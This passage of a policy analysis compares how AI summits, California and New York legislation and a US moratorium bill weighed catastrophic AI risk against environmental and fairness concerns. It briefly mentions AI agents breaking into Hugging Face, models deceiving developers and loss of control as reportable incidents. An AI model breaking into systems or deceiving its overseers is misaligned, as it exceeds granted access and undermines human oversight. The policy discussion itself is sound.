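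AlgorithmWatch wanted governments to stop funding ever larger general-purpose models because of concerns about water, energy, working conditions and the power of large companies. That would also suit many people who fear losing control of AI. Both camps called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, and neither had gained at the other's expense.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

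The US and the UK both declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British spokesperson who said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The US reportedly disliked what the statement did contain, including its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. China and about 60 other countries and regional blocs signed.

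The American refusal suggests another way environmental wording could hurt catastrophic risk policy. Even if it doesn't displace safety text, it could drive away the US, whose signature matters because most of the leading AI developers are American. In Paris this did no direct harm to safety policy, because the statement contained no commitments on catastrophic risk for the US to reject. The Trump administration probably wouldn't have signed a text full of such commitments anyway. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that hasty legislation could kill AI.

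A year later in New Delhi, the US endorsed a declaration that acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. American officials could evidently accept environmental wording when it was about efficiency and came without the Paris statement's other themes. They may have objected mostly to those themes in Paris, although CSIS doesn't rank the American complaints in its account.

### New Delhi

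The New Delhi declaration has 92 endorsers, including the US, the UK, China and Russia. Energy efficiency was one of the summit's seven official themes, and the endorsers stressed the importance of "developing energy efficient AI systems" but didn't mention climate change, emissions or water. The next sentence is about affordable AI, which might widen access and speed up local innovation. Energy appears mainly as a cost that holds back adoption. A country could act on the whole passage while its data centers' total energy consumption kept rising.

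The safety language is just as thin. The endorsers recognized the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and policy frameworks that allow innovation. They didn't say what AI systems should be secure against, and they didn't mention loss of control, biological weapons, or the thresholds from Seoul.

Three months earlier, at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on AI with effective human oversight and safety-by-design, as Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reports. Neither phrase appears in the declaration from his own summit. The US was likely one obstacle, since the White House's science policy chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralized global oversight in his speech at the summit.

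*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary promises made by the companies at the summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first is to publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help researchers and policymakers study AI's effects on jobs and productivity. The second is to do more to test their models in languages and cultures that current tests neglect, especially in poorer countries.

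Multilingual testing has some value for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But the companies promised nothing specific on weapons, loss of control, electricity or water. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of AI's dangers, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

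The New Delhi statement had one sentence fewer on the environment than the Paris statement, and what remained was mostly about efficiency. If environmental concerns had displaced safety in Paris, one would expect them to feature prominently in New Delhi, once safety was gone.

### Growth and adoption as the rival explanation

A better explanation is that governments had decided AI was chiefly an opportunity for economic growth, which left little room for either agenda. According to CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the "action" in the Paris summit's name amounted to adopting AI. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented public and private plans totaling €200 billion. In New Delhi, India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion in AI and related investment over two years.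 Some policymakers told Nolan the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

Much of this money was for data centers, which puts growth in direct conflict with the environmental agenda. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in Paris were more focused in private on building huge data centers in their countries than on safety. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, but the public announcements support it. France advertised its spare nuclear power, which a government campaigning to limit AI's electricity use would be unlikely to do.

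The growth explanation also fits the weak environmental text. France and India could easily include energy because observatories and voluntary principles don't stop anyone from building. Catastrophic risk policy of the kind ministers sketched in Seoul was harder to include, since severe-risk thresholds imply that some models might cross them.

The companies behaved similarly. CSIS found that many of those that had signed the Seoul commitments produced safety frameworks, but that none presented its framework at the Paris summit. On stage, they talked about innovation and showed new products. Discussion of loss of control continued at side events, where Bengio promoted the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred contributors.

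Fairness is the only column that stayed high, with sentences on fairness and inclusion making up 22% of the Bletchley text and 34% of the New Delhi one. Most of the New Delhi sentences on fairness are about giving more countries and people access to AI, which is part of the fairness agenda but also means more AI. Only the Bletchley text mentions bias in AI systems. The parts of the fairness agenda that would restrain companies faded along with the safety text, while the parts that would widen the market remained prominent.

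Growth is only part of the explanation. Enthusiasm for AI's benefits doesn't automatically drive out concern about catastrophe, since the ministers in Seoul devoted a whole chapter to innovation and still wrote the most detailed safety text of the series. Two other things had changed by February 2025, and neither had much to do with the environment. The organizers in Paris doubted the danger, and the new American administration disliked regulation.

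### The return of safety in late 2026

The growth agenda was still strong at the start of September 2026, when members meeting in North Carolina backed the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and reviving manufacturing. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the whole group supported it, including China and Russia.

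Ten weeks later, on November 9, Macron hosted a very different meeting, where governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, particularly for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control". Developers promised to disclose known risks and build mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

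The Paris Call doesn't mention energy, water, emissions or climate. The word "environment" occurs once, in a phrase about conditions that favor research and innovation. The call contains little on fairness beyond a wish for AI to be widely available and for evaluation methods to be accessible to more countries.

Support for the call has grown but remains limited. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies at the launch, and noted that the US, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed. The Dutch government's copy of the call lists nine governments, including the UK, and nine companies. Two weeks later, Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The call contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

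On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's report, he wanted countries to agree on safety measures, standards and ways of testing models, and to set minimum transparency rules. Independent bodies would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and countries that needed help with any of this would get it.

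None of this concerns AI's environmental footprint, but inequality recurs throughout the appeal. Guterres proposed a global fund to help countries build their own AI capacity, and warned that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals. Participants in Barbados also called for shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Those pools would need electricity and cooling, so the fairness agenda could conflict with the environmental one.

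The next day, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems at the Security Council and said their makers had to be accountable, as in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he stressed dangers including autonomous weapons, the possible use of AI in nuclear command, and the spread of falsehoods.

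On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which the UK hopes to agree on during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

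Environmental harm isn't among them. The announcement does mention energy, water and data centers, but in connection with a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules for essential services and extend them to data centers. It treats data centers, which local campaigners see as a source of pollution, as something to protect from attack.

### What brought safety back

Warnings and incidents returned safety to the agenda, and none of the published explanations involves the environment. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that by mid-September AI companies were increasingly calling for slower development. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. In Barbados, Guterres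 cited the developers' own warnings, recent cyberattacks and systems that had behaved in ways their makers hadn't always anticipated. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer fits that description.

Burnham gave two reasons. The first was a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were still under way. The second was the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. The UK's testing body, renamed the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit, had written to him on November 29. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter said there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. It also reported that OpenAI valued its research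 agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity.

The two Paris texts make the best comparison because the same president hosted both meetings. France promoted energy and said little about safety in February 2025, then promoted safety and left out energy in November 2026. The other summits did not trade one subject for the other. Ministers in Seoul had covered both, and the New Delhi summit, held between the two Paris meetings, produced almost nothing on either. The biggest change between the Paris meetings was in the evidence that advanced AI could do serious damage, and the willingness of governments and companies to talk about it changed with it.

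The absence of environmental text from the late 2026 statements could still be a small case of safety crowding out environmental concerns, since leaders have limited time for AI and used it in November to discuss frontier models. However, the November meetings in Paris and Barbados were specifically about safety, so leaving out electricity was no more surprising than leaving out copyright. The environmental agenda also had little to lose, as the summits had given it an observatory, a coalition that AlgorithmWatch considered empty, and voluntary principles on efficiency. The International Energy Agency continued to publish figures on data center electricity use throughout 2026, and this work did not depend on summit declarations.

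## California and New York: frontier safety laws and data center measures in the same states

State laws can carry fines, whereas no court can enforce the promises made at the AI summits. In 2025, California and New York became the first two states to enact laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Their legislators also worked on data center measures in 2025 and 2026, under the same governors and often in the same committees, which makes these states good places to look for competition between the two causes for lawmakers' time.

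| Measure | Agenda | Main content | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Safety plans, audits and shutdown controls for the largest models | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed September 2025 |
| California AB 93 | Environmental | Reports on data centers' water use | Vetoed October 2025 |
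| California AB 222 | Environmental | Reports on data centers' energy use | Never reached the governor |
| California SB 57 | Environmental | Study of who pays for data centers' electricity costs | Signed October 2025 |
| California SB 7 | Fairness | Limits on software that disciplines or fires workers | Vetoed October 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
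| New York Responsible Data Center Development Act | Environmental | One-year pause on permits from 20 megawatts | Passed June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision |
| New York Executive Order 62 | Environmental | Pause on permits from 50 megawatts | In force since July 2026 |

### California's two frontier bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier bills. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to electricity or water. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

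SB 1047's one rule about data centers would have required companies running very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. That would have created a record of who was training large models and where, which a report on water or electricity can't provide. Wiener left the rule out of SB 53, and New York's law has no similar rule.

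SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers.

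The other two agendas appear in SB 53 only in its plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that lawmakers wanted to be equitable and sustainable as well as safe. The law does not require private developers to report electricity or water use. Wiener also wrote a 2023 law that makes large companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, so he has no general objection to environmental reporting. But after his first frontier bill was vetoed, he had good reason to keep the second one narrow.

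### Water, electricity and workplace bills in 2025

Diane Papan, who chairs the Assembly's water committee, introduced AB 93. According to the Office of Assemblymember Papan (2025), the bill would have required a data center to give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a business license, and to report its actual use later. California Coastkeeper Alliance, a clean-water group, worked with her on the draft. Papan called it "simply a disclosure bill", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

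She had already weakened the bill to get it passed. *Data center reporting rules head to Calif. governor amid water use concerns* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) reports that she removed a clause the week before the final vote that would have made companies certify their water use a second time. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval on September 11, 2025, and the Legislature finished work on SB 53 two days later.

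Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and vetoed AB 93 on October 11. In the veto message, quoted in Briefly's *California cracks down on water theft but spares data centers*, he described California as well placed to support data center construction and said he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without knowing the full impact on businesses and their customers. Humboldt Baykeeper's *Newsom promotes climate leadership abroad, blocks data center transparency at home* reports that Coastkeeper's director, Sean Bothwell, was "incredibly surprised".

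SB 57, by Senator Steve Padilla, fared better because most of it had been removed. Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply* describes early proposals for statewide limits on consumption, which lawmakers reduced to disclosure and coordination. The version of SB 57 that Newsom signed only let the state's utility regulator study whether other customers were paying the costs of serving data centers.

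AB 222 would have required data centers to report their energy use. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which also reviewed SB 53 and SB 7. The bill failed in the Legislature, so it has no veto message. It was the most relevant of the group to frontier oversight because large electricity use can indicate large training runs. AB 93 would have sent water figures to local suppliers, which could have used them only for planning.

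SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was a fairness bill backed by labor unions. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Newsom vetoed it two days after vetoing AB 93. He agreed that such software could harm workers, but thought the notice rules would burden businesses using harmless tools without addressing specific abuses.

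### Did SB 53 cost the other bills their chance?

Newsom didn't cite SB 53 as a reason for either veto, but that is weak evidence against a trade, since governors seldom announce that they have traded one bill for another. The timing is slightly stronger evidence. The Legislature sent him SB 53, AB 93, SB 57 and SB 7 in the same month, so passing a frontier law didn't stop lawmakers from finishing bills on the other two agendas. They did drop AB 222, but if another bill displaced it, AB 93 or SB 57, the other two data center bills, more likely did so than SB 53.

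Newsom had just approved reporting duties for AI developers when he objected to them for data centers, but the bills differed in scope and preparation. SB 53 places its main burdens on a handful of very large companies, while AB 93 would have reached data center operators across the state and SB 7 would have reached almost any employer using the software in question. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which also followed a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. His office had done no comparable preparation for the environmental and labor bills.

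Another possibility is that SB 53 gave Newsom political cover. After signing a prominent AI law, he could veto lesser-known AI bills and still present himself as a regulator. His record is a rough check on this. In 2024 he vetoed the frontier bill but signed more than a dozen other AI bills, so he was evidently willing to regulate other parts of the technology without signing a frontier law. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and several other AI bills, including one on companion chatbots. His decision on the frontier bill did not determine his decisions on the others in either year.

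The Legislature dropped the AB 93 veto in January 2026 without voting on an override, according to LegiScan's *CA AB93*. That spring, the Assembly voted on new data center transparency bills. Assemblyman Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican from Indio, voted for them because his constituents were asking about health, energy, water and their utility bills, according to his office's *Assemblyman Jeff Gonzalez Supports Data Center Transparency and Accountability Measures*. Such concerns can lead legislators with no interest in frontier models to vote for disclosure.

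### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented it as protection against disaster. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025.

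As passed, New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The sponsors had already removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

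Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the Legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers then replaced most of the text with a version modeled on SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

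The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies from January 1, 2027, and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the relevant authorities. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these reports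 and summaries and can write further reporting rules.

The amendments weakened RAISE in some respects, including by removing its ban on dangerous releases. They strengthened it in others, including by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Hochul had negotiated the main concessions by December 2025, and lawmakers didn't begin pushing for a data center moratorium until the following spring, so the moratorium can't explain why RAISE lost the ban. A more likely reason is that Hochul had a weaker model in SB 53, which the industry had already accepted.

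### From a three-year pause to the governor's order

The campaign for a pause began with a bill from Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles that would have stopped new large data centers for three years. More than 100 people rallied for it at the Capitol in May 2026 and then lobbied 50 legislative offices, according to Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*. That month, Hochul told reporters she wasn't considering "a flat-out moratorium".

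In early June, legislators shortened the pause to a year and added it to a larger bill. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would stop the state's environmental department from issuing new approvals to data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Sites already under construction could continue. Utilities would have to charge large data centers separately for the costs they create, and every data center of at least five megawatts would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030 and 90% starting in 2040.

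The bill also requires the department to finish a study of the industry's effects within 18 months, but the pause lasts only 12. If the study takes the full 18 months, officials could resume approving sites six months before they have the final evidence the pause was supposed to provide.

Both houses passed the bill on June 4. Hochul had preferred to leave the decision to municipalities, but on July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, which halts certain environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) says the order came out of her talks with the Legislature. King's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that she promised progress would not bring higher utility bills, depleted water or noise, none of which concerns the capabilities of the AI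 models the data centers run.

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service completes its environmental study. Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the study. The study must cover energy demand, water use and air quality, among other effects. Data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt.

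The difference between a 20-megawatt and a 50-megawatt threshold matters little for the largest AI projects. In June, 28 large data centers were waiting to connect to New York's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, according to *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026). They average about 346 megawatts each, well above both thresholds. The 20-megawatt threshold mainly adds smaller and regional facilities.

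The order soon became a centerpiece of Hochul's reelection campaign. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that voters backed it by two to one in an August poll, though in October only 2% called AI data centers their most important issue. Hochul also wanted developers to supply their own power or pay extra for it, and to give local communities about $1 million per megawatt. At that rate the average project in the queue would owe nearly $350 million, but the developer could pay without disclosing which models it planned to train.

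Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the Legislature's bill. Environmental groups and many Democratic lawmakers kept pressing for the bill after July. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and if she vetoes it, she can defend the decision by pointing to the order. The bill's strongest competitor is thus another environmental measure that much of the industry can accept.

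### The same sponsors with different allies

At least six New York senators sponsored both RAISE and the moratorium bill: Kristen Gonzalez, Krueger, Patricia Fahy, Pete Harckham, Robert Jackson and Rachel May. In the Assembly, PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* lists Bores, who had sponsored RAISE, among the moratorium's cosponsors. Adding a name to a bill takes little effort, so the overlap is stronger evidence of sympathy than of shared work, but it shows that leading supporters of frontier regulation didn't see the moratorium as a threat to that regulation.

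Gonzalez is the clearest link between the agendas. She chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, which reviewed RAISE, and she was the moratorium's lead sponsor in the Senate. She also wrote a 2024 law on state agencies' use of automated decision-making, a subject close to the fairness agenda. She handled the three subjects as separate bills, though as chair she could in principle have combined them or held one back to make room for another.

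Gonzalez's allies on the moratorium were environmental groups. In announcing its passage, she thanked Food & Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice organizations, and talked about energy bills, natural resources and pollution. NY Renews (2026), a climate coalition, added that data centers threaten jobs and do little for working people. Bores and Gounardes had made their case for the frontier safety law with warnings from AI scientists.

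RAISE also had more bipartisan support than the moratorium. The Senate approved the final RAISE amendments by 58 to 1, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*, and the original act had two Republican sponsors. The moratorium passed largely along party lines. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the Senate vote as 44 to 16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives 43 to 17. The comparison slightly overstates support for RAISE, because the 58 senators were voting for a version that the governor had already softened. Still, a safety law tied to the moratorium would probably have lost most of its Republican support.

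Opponents have been more willing than supporters to treat frontier safety laws and data center measures as a single subject. In *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks the governor's order as coming "on top of all the other AI regulations" New York is pursuing. It counts more than 200 pending AI bills in the state and warns that such measures help China. This kind of argument could harm catastrophic risk policy by persuading legislators that a modest reporting law is part of a campaign to stop AI, even if the policy's advocates never mention data centers.

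California's bills had even less in common. Wiener worked with AI safety groups, Papan with a clean-water group and McNerney with unions. Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee handled both the frontier and workplace bills, but that doesn't mean their supporters formed a coalition. In both states the bills mostly proceeded separately, though in New York some of the same people led the work on them.

### What each New York agency would know

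If Hochul signs the moratorium bill, the environmental department will have to report the number, location, acreage and electricity demand of the state's data centers, including active proposals. The report must also estimate the greenhouse gases from each existing site, along with water consumption, air pollution and noise. The report would be a useful starting point for finding very large AI facilities, but the bill doesn't require the department to report which company rents a site, what chips it contains, or how much of the electricity goes to training.

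RAISE has the opposite gap. It requires large frontier developers to file a statement every two years with their names, main owners, contacts and New York office addresses, but not a list of the data centers where they train or run their models. The financial services department would have a list of developers and the environmental department would have a list of data centers, but neither measure requires them to match the two.

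New York could fix this without another statute. The RAISE office may consider extra reporting requirements that serve "safety and transparency", and that wording may be broad enough to let it ask developers where they train their largest models. An official could then compare the answers with the environmental department's figures on electricity demand. The comparison would still miss many sites, because RAISE covers models used in New York even if they were trained elsewhere, while the environmental report covers only buildings in the state.

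The two measures are unlikely to compete for much agency staff or money, because different departments would carry them out and both charge the industry. Frontier developers will pay the costs of the RAISE office in proportion to their shares, and large data centers would pay for their own public hearings and for the work of setting their utility rates. The bill includes no such charge for the 18-month environmental study, so the study could still strain the department responsible for it.

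### How much legislative time the bills took

The best direct evidence that time was short comes from Kelles, in a newsletter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Budget negotiations had run so long that members had about a week left for policy. To use that week efficiently, they merged language from five data center bills into one. Three were her own, including the moratorium, and the other two dealt with electricity costs and payments to local communities. The combined bill also gained rules on wages.

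Lawmakers had limited policy bandwidth, so they combined proposals that shared a subject, and nobody added anything about frontier models. An energy campaigner could easily accept wage rules in a data center bill to win over unions, but rules on biological weapons would have drawn in different committees and companies. Limited time therefore favors proposals that fit together, and may delay a frontier bill until lawmakers can consider it separately.

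The Legislature had passed RAISE a year before the end-of-session rush of June 2026 and finished amending it that March, so New York never had to choose between a frontier law and a moratorium in the same few days. If both had been unfinished in June, legislators might have had to drop one, and Kelles's account suggests that the choice would have been hard.

*Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that New York's Legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, including AI bills on children's chatbots and toys, so it clearly wasn't limited by the number of bills it could pass. Most bills take little time, but contested ones need negotiations between legislative leaders and the governor, which Hochul often leaves until December. She settled RAISE in December 2025 and may settle the moratorium in December 2026, so even in her busiest month she would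 have to negotiate only one of them each year.

Public records also don't show proposals that nobody introduced. For example, a senator's aide who spent the spring on water permits might otherwise have drafted an audit requirement for frontier developers. Finding such cases would require interviewing staff or comparing many legislatures with different mixes of bills. California and New York are too similar for that comparison, because both have Democratic governors and legislative majorities, and New York copied much of its frontier law from California.

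Maine had no comparable frontier law when its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Evidently, a moratorium can pass a legislature and then be vetoed without a frontier law affecting either outcome. By October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or pause, and members of Congress had proposed a national one.

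Foley & Lardner's *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium* lists Virginia, Michigan and Pennsylvania among the states considering restrictions, and notes that New York has not been one of the busiest markets for very large data centers. A pause in a busier state would affect more projects and probably meet stronger industry opposition. If legislators there were also trying to pass their first frontier law in the same session, they would have to choose which measure to prioritize, which New York did not have to do.

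## The US bill to halt AI data center construction

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, covered frontier models and data centers in a single bill, while California and New York handled them in separate bills. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of AI data centers across the US until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, household bills and the climate.

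The idea of a national moratorium came from environmental groups. In December 2025, more than 200 organizations led by Food & Water Watch asked congressional leaders for one, citing electricity bills and climate change (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them, but the reasons in his bill are mostly different.

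### Two identical bills

Sanders introduced S. 4214 in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced H.R. 9442 in the House on June 24. Both bills are titled the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and their wording is identical apart from formal headings. The House bill even repeats the March figure for Elon Musk's wealth, $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction".

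The sponsors described the same bill in different ways. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presented it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and listed the "future of humanity" among the things it would protect. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although the bill still contains the original phrase. Representative Terri Sewell of Alabama, a cosponsor, stressed data centers' demand for water and other public resources in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (Office of Representative Terri Sewell, 2026).

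By the end of August, neither bill had advanced. S. 4214 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). H.R. 9442 had gone from 10 sponsors to 15, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). It needs the attention of two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs, presumably because it combines a construction halt with an export ban. One disadvantage of mixing subjects in a single bill is that it can involve more committees.

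*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium. Possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 have been more evasive about Sanders's wider call to pause AI. None of those who responded to Axios supported it, but almost none criticized it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

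### The findings

A bill's findings explain why Congress is acting and create no legal duties. Sanders's bill has 16 findings, and nearly all quote or paraphrase AI scientists and business leaders. Ten appear under the heading of "catastrophic consequences", including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The other six record calls for regulation or a pause, including the March 2023 pause letter, which Sanders quotes at length. Another is a later statement by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

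Six of the ten "catastrophic consequences" are about work, such as a prediction by the head of Ford that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs. Electricity comes up once, in an entry on a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Sanders lists this entry among the warnings, though it isn't a warning. The findings don't mention water, emissions or pollution. They cover loss of control over AI but not its deliberate misuse to kill large numbers of people, for example with biological weapons.

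Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) argues for the same remedy on very different grounds. It stresses that residential electricity rates rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, after rising 4% in the previous five years, and that by 2028 cooling AI data centers could take as much water as 18.5 million households use.

The extinction warnings didn't deter the group. Noor reports that its policy director, Mitch Jones, applauded the bill because of the harms data centers bring wherever companies build them. An environmental group could evidently support the bill without endorsing or even mentioning Hinton's odds.

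### What would stop

The halt would apply to any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It would also apply to any site above 20 megawatts that either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers). Connected sites under common control would count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by dividing a campus into 15-megawatt buildings.

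Neither test measures training compute. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that many ordinary cloud data centers also have dense racks and high power demand. A large site could therefore fall under the halt without running any AI. A campaigner worried about the local grid would have little reason to object, but halting such a site would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

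The US bill would stop construction already under way, whereas New York's bill would let it continue. Owners could keep operating existing data centers and training models in them, but they couldn't upgrade the facilities. The bill doesn't define "upgrading," but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so installing newer chips might qualify. If so, the halt would hold American computing power near its present level; otherwise, developers could keep adding capacity inside buildings they already own.

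Models would improve even with fixed hardware, because developers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. At the rate the IEA cites, a training run on the same machines would be equivalent to one using eight times as much compute after two years. The bill would restrict one of the things AI development needs, though Sanders's office called it a pause in development.

### What would lift the halt

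Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that met eight conditions.

| What the new laws must ensure | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Federal officials review and approve AI products before release | Safety, privacy, civil rights and the "future of humanity" |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Jobs |
| AI companies share their wealth with the public | Income |
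| New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills | Household costs |
| New data centers don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environment |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Local control |
| They receive no government subsidies | Public money |
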